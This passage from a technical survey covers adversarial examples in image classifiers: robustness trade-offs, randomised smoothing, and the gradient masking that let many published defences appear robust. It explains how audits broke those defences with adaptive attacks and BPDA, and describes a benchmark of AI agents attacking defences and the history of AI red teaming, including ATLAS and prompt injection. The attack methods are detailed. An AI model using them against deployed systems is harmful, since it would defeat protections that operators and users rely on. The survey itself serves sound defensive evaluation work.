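The first gap is the better measure of how much accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness, because the second also reflects differences in architecture. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. Leaving those models out reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 13.96 points and changes the others by about half a point or less.

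The averages include many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, only 1.7 points below 95.34%, Bunzel's reference figure for large WideResNets. However, most of the ten were trained on millions of synthetic images, so robust training itself probably lowers clean accuracy by more than 1.7 points.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose images belong to class +1 or −1. One pixel value equals the class in 95% of images and its opposite in the rest. Each of 100 other values averages 0.3 times the class, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of those 100 values has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier relies on them. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.6 can shift that average from 0.3 to −0.3 for class +1, and accuracy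 falls to 0.1%. The same change moves the first pixel from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses only that pixel is 95% accurate with or without the attack, but it is nearly five percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than one that uses the other 100. Photographs need not behave like this, and some researchers argue that better training can remove the trade-off.

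Training also takes longer. By Bartoldson's estimate, the usual ten-step attack makes each training step nine times as expensive.

The protection is also narrow. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image. Changing the norm poses a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one colour value by 127 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps allowed by the usual L-infinity budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points over ten CIFAR-10 models. Its data need some caution, since it lists one network's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench lists it as 60.73%.

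### Do robust models categorise images as people do?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested whether classifiers that ignore imperceptible changes have learned categories more like ours, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. The researchers took two at a time and searched an image generator's output for pictures on which the two classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one labelled "lion" by the first and "race car" by the second. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

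Each classifier matched people's choices on its own pictures between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people read the pictures in similar ways. The search looked for each classifier's weak spots, but in a simulation, a classifier that shared people's categories still scored at least 85.5%, so the search itself did not force the low scores.

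Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same label to all images within a small distance of each training photograph, and these pictures can lie well outside that range.

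### Guarantees instead of tests

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas certified defences prove that no perturbation within a budget can change the label. One of the best known is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved an exact guarantee in 2019. It replaces the classifier's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Train a classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
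2. To label a new image, add fresh noise to make 100 copies and pick the most common label.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, calculate a value p that the true probability of the label exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above 0.5, output the label with a guaranteed L2 radius of R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

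The proof works because moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. In the example, a move of 0.1 lowers the probability from 90% to 81% at worst. It can't fall to 50%, where another label could win the vote, until the move reaches 0.32. The proof holds regardless of how the attacker finds the perturbation or how the network is built.

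Each certified answer takes 100,000 runs of the network, and the guaranteed radius is fairly small. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius in this example is at most 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee is for L2 changes, and on a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.32 covers an L-infinity budget of only about 1.5/255, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

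Other certified defences calculate how far a perturbation can shift the output of each layer, which suits L-infinity budgets. RobustBench includes a small network of this type, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its designers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the images correctly under any permitted perturbation, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so no future attack can lower the score by more than 0.4 percentage points. The record network's 73.71% has no proven lower bound of this kind. But the certified network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the record network's 93.68%.

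## Checking whether a robustness claim holds

A defence can withstand a standard attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. The linear classifier from the section on the fast gradient sign method shows how. It gave an image a score of +2, and changing each of its 784 pixel values by 0.1 lowered the score to −1.92 and flipped the label. Suppose a defender multiplies every score by 100. The labels stay the same because the sign of each score doesn't change. The old perturbation still fools the classifier, taking the score from +200 to −192.

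But the attack can no longer find that perturbation. For a score s, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.127 at a score of 2 and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ at a score of 200. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the program rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method adds nothing to the image, and PGD stays at its starting point. A tester would report that the attack had failed. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss makes the gradient nonzero again, and the attack succeeds.

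Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence hides or spoils the gradient, so attacks fail although the adversarial examples still exist.

### Defensive distillation

A well-known defence failed in much the same way. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015:

1. Train a network, dividing its scores by a constant T (the "temperature") before turning them into probabilities.
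2. Relabel the training images with the probabilities this network gives them.
3. Train a second network on the new labels, with the same T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The second network is trained with its scores divided by T, so it learns scores large enough to be confident after the division. Without the division, the scores are about T times larger than they need to be, and the gradient of the loss almost disappears. On MNIST, the success rate of the saliency-map attack fell from about 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot's group attributed this drop to the gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of about 10³⁰.

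In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled distilled networks every time. Their objective uses the gap between two scores, and the slope of that gap doesn't vanish when the gap is large. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that an even simpler method, dividing the scores by a large constant, also breaks distillation.

### Ten detectors

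By 2017 many researchers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, each against up to three attackers. The first attacker didn't know about the detector and attacked only the classifier. The second knew everything about both. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector but had to train a copy on different images.

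Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner report that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier alone and to fool it without setting off the detector.

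| Detector | Images | Attacks caught, attacker unaware (%) | Change needed, no detector | Change needed, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network that examines the image | MNIST | 98 | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies | MNIST | 75 | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies | CIFAR-10 | 95 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

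To fool a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", which scores highest whenever the detector flags an input. They then ran their usual attack on the merged classifier to find inputs that it would give the target label rather than "adversarial".

This approach failed against the detector in the last two rows, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, and a tester who stopped there could have reported a robust defence. Carlini and Wagner found that their objective was hard to optimise, so they directly attacked a set of randomised copies of the network, aiming for the same wrong label on all of them, and succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.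 It increased the change needed on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, which fits poorly with their summary, although the altered images still looked normal.

Another detector picked up a quirk of the MNIST dataset that looked like a real difference between ordinary and adversarial images. It used principal component analysis, which describes images using directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. Adversarial digits stood out in the directions with the least variation. This happened because MNIST digits have a black border whose pixels are nearly always exactly 0, and attacks made those pixels slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

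Detection rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms. The detector that examines inner layers caught 81% of attacks but rejected 28% of ordinary images. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would reject about 280 harmless images for every attack it received. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary images.

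### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, audited the defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. They left out two defences with proofs and one claimed to be robust only to black-box attacks. Seven of the remaining nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They describe three causes and a way around each.

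**Steps without a usable gradient.** Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier makes an error when one pixel reaches 0.6. The pixel is at 0.53, which rounds to 0.5. A small change, say to 0.531, leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the image through the defence as usual, but compute the gradient as if rounding left every value unchanged. This gradient shows that brightening the pixel raises the loss, and three steps of 0.01 take the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works with any smooth substitute that behaves roughly like the step it replaces.

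One defence relied on randomness, resizing each image at random and padding it with a random border. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, and accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random draws, as in the attack used to make the 3D-printed turtle. This reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

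Some defences clean the image in many small steps before classifying it. A gradient computed back through these steps can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can use BPDA again, computing the gradient as if the cleaning changed nothing, or search only among images that the cleaning leaves alone.

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defences as completely broken, with 0% to 9% accuracy left. The seventh, which cleans MNIST digits with an image generator, kept 55%. In theory it has no robustness, but its cleaning is imprecise enough to interfere with the attack.

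One of the six, thermometer encoding, was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow's group had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. But its designers also tested it on adversarial images made against a different model, and those lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the 80% figure could not have been right. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

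The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the reported accuracy of either.

### Thirteen defences that had tried

These audits changed how researchers tested their work. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

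Tramèr and colleagues then audited thirteen defences from leading conferences. The designers had already tested almost all of these defences with adaptive attacks, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The table combines some of their results with results from the 2018 audit. All are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, except those for random resizing, which are for ImageNet.

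| Defence | Audit | Accuracy before the audit (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50 | 0 |
| The same with adversarial training | 2018 | 80 | 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with an image generator) | 2018 | 46 | 9 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2020 | 13.1 | 0 |
| The same with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
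| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57 | under 5 |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 2020 | 24 | under 0.5 |

The rounding problem occurred in the error-correcting defence, which combines many small classifiers. Its code squeezed their scores into the range 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using Carlini and Wagner's objective lowered accuracy from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts per label, lowered accuracy to below 5%.

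Max-Mahalanobis training assigns each class a target point, and the classifier picks the class whose point is nearest to the network's output. The highest score was near 0 and the others were near −200, almost exactly the gap in the example at the start of this section. Dividing the scores by a constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced the usual loss with the distance to the target point of a wrong class. Minimising this distance almost eliminated the remaining accuracy.

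k-Winners-Take-All masks the gradient on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. The successful attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Adversarial training alone does far better than 0.16%, so here too the extra defence did harm. As in one-step training, the network had learned only from weak attacks.

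Sometimes an attack failed because it had the wrong objective. One detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. It can catch PGD, which makes the classifier unusually confident, and attacks that look for the smallest change, which stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, although its designers had reported catching 71.4%.

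In every case, the successful attack was simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success in breaking all thirteen doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 audit is better evidence of that share, since it covered every defence at the conference that met its criteria. Anyone with the code can check the results by running the altered images through the classifier, so they don't depend on trusting Carlini, who co-wrote all three audits. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

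According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

### A procedure for testing a defence

The audits suggest the following order of work:

1. Write the claim in a form that a test could refute, such as "90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, against an attacker with full access".
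2. Get the code and the trained model. Classify the same unaltered images several times, then add random noise. One of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered digits in 5–10% of attempts, so an attacker could simply resubmit an image until it failed.
3. Look through the code for rounding, randomness, long loops and widely separated scores, and check how often the gradient is zero.
4. Run PGD with hundreds of steps and several random starts, at budgets from zero up to 0.5.
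5. Attack the same images without the gradient, using the Square Attack, a label-only attack, and images made against a similar model.
6. Compare the results with the warning signs in the table below.
7. Design an attack for this defence. Replace or average over the parts that block the gradient, include any detector, and choose an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to success.
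8. Find out why the remaining attacks fail, and improve them.
9. Count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack.
10. Run the same attacks on the network without the defence, and on adversarial training alone if the defence includes it.

Step 9 can change the result considerably. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 90. The better attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but the classifier withstands both attacks on only 10 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

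Step 10 guards against a poor baseline. One of the seven papers in the audit of detectors proposed classifying digits from a few combinations of pixels. This almost tripled the change needed to fool a small network, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended small network.

If the designers change the defence after the test, they need to test it again with a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to a model's final test on unseen data.

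They also list five warning signs of gradient masking:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should find a higher loss, so the longer attack is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and the gradient as well |
| An attack with no limit on its budget sometimes fails | Such an attacker can replace the whole image |
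| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should be far more effective than guessing |
| A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

The network with the error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey. By the third row of the table, this is a sign of gradient masking. The paper that proposed the defence instead cited the results as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew.

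A warning sign proves only that an attack was too weak. When the Square Attack does better than PGD, for example, the defence may be masking its gradient, or the tester may have given PGD too few steps. The reported accuracy is too high in both cases, but only masking is a flaw in the defence.

The absence of warning signs proves even less. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete, but researchers began to use it as a test that a defence passed if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the signs don't cover every kind of masking. Their paper, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, is about defences that add random noise inside the network.

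### What AutoAttack can and can't replace

Few testers have time to design a new attack for every defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong minimum test. It runs four attacks and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD with momentum on the usual loss. It halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best image so far.
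2. **APGD-DLR** is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly treats the boundary as flat, but it also keeps pulling the image back towards the original.
4. **Square Attack** changes random squares of pixels and uses no gradient.

The ratio in the second attack is

−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

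If an image of a dog scores 7 for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for truck, the ratio is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. Inflated scores therefore don't make the gradient unusable for this attack, although the attack needs at least three classes. The Square Attack is another check, because it works even if the gradient is zero everywhere.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART*, in all but one case the robust accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

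RobustBench, the leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, generally accepts only models that have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules roughly match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. They exclude defences that AutoAttack can't measure reliably, though an excluded defence may still be useful. Randomised smoothing, for instance, comes with a proof of robustness, but it breaks the rule on repeatable outputs because it takes a vote over copies of the image with random noise added.

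AutoAttack can still miss errors in models that satisfy the rules. *Auto-ART* cites an attack that did better on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for cases where one part of the loss outweighs another. It also cites evidence that the TRADES form of adversarial training masks the model's gradient under some training settings.

### Can AI agents do the auditing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could carry out these attacks. An agent here is a language model that can write and run programs, read the results and try again.

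AutoAdvExBench started from about 612,000 papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of that code could not be made to run within a few hours. The benchmark uses the 51 implementations that did run, which come from 46 papers. It adds 24 teaching versions from a Google course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, an AI agent has to alter 1,000 images within the usual L-infinity budget. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on clean ones.

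Asking a model directly for a working attack never succeeded. The researchers therefore split the job into four steps:

1. Write a program that runs the defence on an image and returns its probabilities.
2. Make that program differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, completed step 1 for 31 of the 51 research defences, step 2 for 22, step 3 for 13 and step 4 for 11. Much of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Gradient masking also stopped the models. In one case, a model tried to make a defence differentiable by inventing a gradient based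 on the sum of the pixel values, which is useless to an attacker. When a defence's gradient pointed the wrong way, the model never found a correct fix.

The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, March 2025) gives two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research defences. The abstract gives 13%, while a figure caption gives 17%, or 9 of 51. The main text derives the 13% from 6 of 51, and the breakdown by steps also lists six successful attacks. Six is therefore the better-supported count, but 6 of 51 is 11.8%, so the rate should be 12%. The conference version, also from 2025, keeps the 13% and adds newer results.

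| Agent | Research defences broken (%) | Teaching versions broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 (12 by count) | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Best combination of agents | 37 | 87 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions of the defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Testing only on the teaching versions would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

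The success rule also means that a perfect agent would score less than 100%. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 87.14% to 44.04%, just above half the original accuracy (43.57%), so even that result would count as a failure. The benchmark also includes several later forms of adversarial training, among them TRADES. The best attack on TRADES left 57.2% accuracy, which may reflect the strength of the defence more than a weakness in the agent. The published totals therefore don't separate agents' failures from defences that hold up.

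The scores are also out of date. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models. Agents have improved at related work since then. *Claudini*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes agents that devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing methods against language models. Today's agents would probably break more of the 51 defences. If an agent could break defences reliably, designers could use it to run an adaptive attack before they publish.

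## How attack research became part of AI red teaming

The audits of 2017 to 2020 tried to break defences as a hostile outsider would, which is roughly what security specialists mean by red teaming. But red teaming is much older than adversarial examples, and it did not come to machine learning through research on them.

### From war games to software

In American war games during the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team the American one. The red team acted as the enemy would, so planners could find weaknesses in a plan before a real opponent did. The armed forces tested their computers similarly, using groups called tiger teams. In the early 1970s, an Air Force team broke into Multics, an operating system whose designers had made security a priority. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a red team from the National Security Agency got into Defense Department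 networks with publicly available hacking tools.

Software companies adopted the method too. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes red teaming as an independent security team deliberately exploiting a system through any means possible. According to the paper, developers use threat modelling to estimate how much damage an attack would do, and red teams help estimate how likely the attack is.

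An attacker who can use "any means possible" has much more freedom than one in the tests described in earlier sections. A researcher who measures robust accuracy sets limits on what the attacker may change, then looks for the strongest attack within those limits. A red team trying to get a banned image past a filter might perturb the pixels, but it might also trick a moderator into giving up a password.

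### Ready-made attacks

At first, anyone who wanted to run a published attack usually had to program it from the paper. If the attack failed, the model might be robust or the code might be faulty. CleverHans, a free software library, addressed this with standard versions of the attacks, so two testers could run the same code on different models and compare the results. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

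The library's rules required testers to report the version, the attacks and every setting. If a bug fix changed a benchmark result, the library got a new major version number to warn researchers not to compare results from before and after the fix.

But the library can't assure researchers that a model with high benchmark accuracy is robust, although Papernot and colleagues write that it does. Gradient masking defeats even correctly programmed attacks. Their example of a good report is 97.9% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3, but that is a one-step attack, the easiest kind to defeat without making the model robust. Shared code can also spread mistakes. Biggio's 2025 keynote lists incorrect versions of PGD in widely used libraries.

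Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released Foolbox in 2017. It worked with models from several machine-learning frameworks, and its attacks adjusted their own settings to find the smallest perturbation that caused an error. A tester could therefore run white-box and label-only attacks on one model through the same interface and compare the sizes of the perturbations they found.

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) followed in 2018. In early 2020, Kumar and colleagues wanted tools of this kind to cover attacks that steal a model or reveal its training data. Later versions of ART covered these attacks, so a tester could use one library to test a model against several kinds of attack.

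These libraries suited people who knew machine learning, which most security staff did not. Microsoft's Counterfit, released in 2021, let users run attacks from ART and a text-attack library through a command line similar to those of ordinary hacking tools, so a security analyst could attack a hosted model without writing the attack. Counterfit started as scripts that Microsoft's testers wrote for individual models, which makes it a clear case of research attacks becoming red-team tools.

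### Contests between attackers and defenders

Researchers at Google organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 conference with separate tracks for attacks and defences. Every attack ran against every defence on images no contestant had seen, with L-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Testers could see how an attack did against dozens of defences its designers had never examined. According to Papernot and colleagues, a version of the momentum attack that attacked several models at once won both attack tracks.

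The contest measured white-box robustness poorly because contestants couldn't tailor an attack to a particular defence. The system that came second in the defence track combined an adversarially trained network with random resizing and padding. Random resizing and padding alone failed completely in the 2018 audit.

In 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which did not use a norm to limit how far attackers could change an image. A classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed clearly showed one or the other. The classifier could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake counted as a defeat.

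This addressed the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers don't keep their changes to an image within a mathematical norm. A tester could now try rotations, drawings or odd photographs under agreed rules. But people had to look at the images, whereas a computer can check a norm instantly.

### GARD

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). To explain the danger, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The best-known experiment of this kind, by Eykholt and colleagues, tested laboratory classifiers, not a self-driving car.

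DARPA's funding call for GARD asked for theory, algorithms and ways of evaluating defences. The evaluation tools are the easiest part to assess, because DARPA (2021) released them to the public. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, a page on the programme's results, lists three that matter for testers:

- Armory, a virtual testbed, lets a tester repeat a whole evaluation of a defence instead of rebuilding it from a paper's description.
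- ART, which IBM had started before GARD, supplies attacks and defences.
- APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. A tester can use it to see how a detector handles real patches without printing and photographing any.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. He also said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and noise patterns. The state of the art was still limited, since that year's record CIFAR-10 network got more than a quarter of attacked images wrong. IBM has since worked with a programme run by the same AI office to make a version of ART, one of GARD's tools, for defence uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*.

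### What companies knew in 2020

Few companies used this research. Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Only five said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said phishing and malware were the main threats and attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed popular machine-learning frameworks were already secure against such attacks.

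The researchers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations choosing it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Hidden backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

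The kind of attack researchers had studied most ranked near the bottom. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. They think poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. The votes add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack.

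The survey reports its best-known result inconsistently. Its introduction puts the number of organisations that lacked the right tools at 25 of 28, but its detailed findings put it at 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. SecurityWeek repeated the first count, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, gives the share as 89%. The correct share is 88%, so the error hardly matters. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it included no startups and 22 of the 28 organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Companies in general may have been even less prepared.

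### From a threat matrix to ATLAS

Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. That October, Microsoft and MITRE released one, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with help from 11 other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that the matrix followed ATT&CK's layout so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a new system.

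The matrix let a red team plan a perturbation attack as one step in a longer operation. Microsoft had found that attackers combine ordinary methods, such as phishing, with attacks on the model, and that stealing a model is often preparation for an evasion attack. In one published example of this sequence, researchers used the surrogate attack described in earlier sections against a security product, Proofpoint's e-mail filter. They trained their own copy of the filter's model, learned from the copy what would get through, and then evaded the real filter.

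Microsoft's announcement gives weaker evidence of how common such attacks were. It reports a "notable increase" over four years but gives no numbers for it. It also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of "AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. On MITRE's page, the forecast became 30% of all cyberattacks, a far larger claim.

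The matrix became MITRE ATLAS, whose list of updates begins in June 2021. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That release also began to grade the evidence for each technique:

- *Feasible* means that it has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
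- *Realized* means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Before this, a reader could easily mistake an academic experiment in the catalogue for a crime. A red team can now start with techniques that attackers have actually used.

By May 2026, ATLAS had about 101 techniques in 16 categories called tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. One tactic covers preparing an attack and includes both making adversarial examples and training surrogate models. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new code that lets defenders rehearse attacks on their own systems. Its first scenarios involve slipping malicious instructions to a company's chatbot.

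### NIST's common vocabulary

ATLAS describes what an attacker might do, but red teams also have to report what they assumed in a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides terms for this in its taxonomy, AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone testing an image classifier can write "black-box evasion, NISTAML.025" and add that the attacker could only submit queries, and a reader at another company can look up what that means. The document is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark.

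Much of the taxonomy comes directly from perturbation research. It describes the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool, universal perturbations, and physical attacks that use printed glasses or stickers on road signs. It also recommends that developers test defences with strong adaptive attacks.

The taxonomy has separate indexes for attacks on systems that make predictions and attacks on systems that generate content. Evasion, its name for attacks with adversarial examples, appears only in the predictive index. The generative index includes leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. Both halves describe attackers in a similar way, but perturbation attacks are a much smaller part of the generative half.

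### The first corporate teams

It is unclear which company formed the first AI red team. Microsoft says it formed its own in 2018. Yet Kumar and his seven Microsoft colleagues wrote in early 2020 that Facebook had been first and that the idea was unexplored elsewhere. Microsoft's announcement of the threat matrix later that year describes an Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team that routinely assessed the security of important models. Perhaps Microsoft later counted earlier work of this kind as red teaming.

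Microsoft also calls its team one of the first to cover both security and "responsible AI", which includes harmful or biased output. The 2020 interviews had dealt only with failures caused by a malicious attacker, not wider safety problems.

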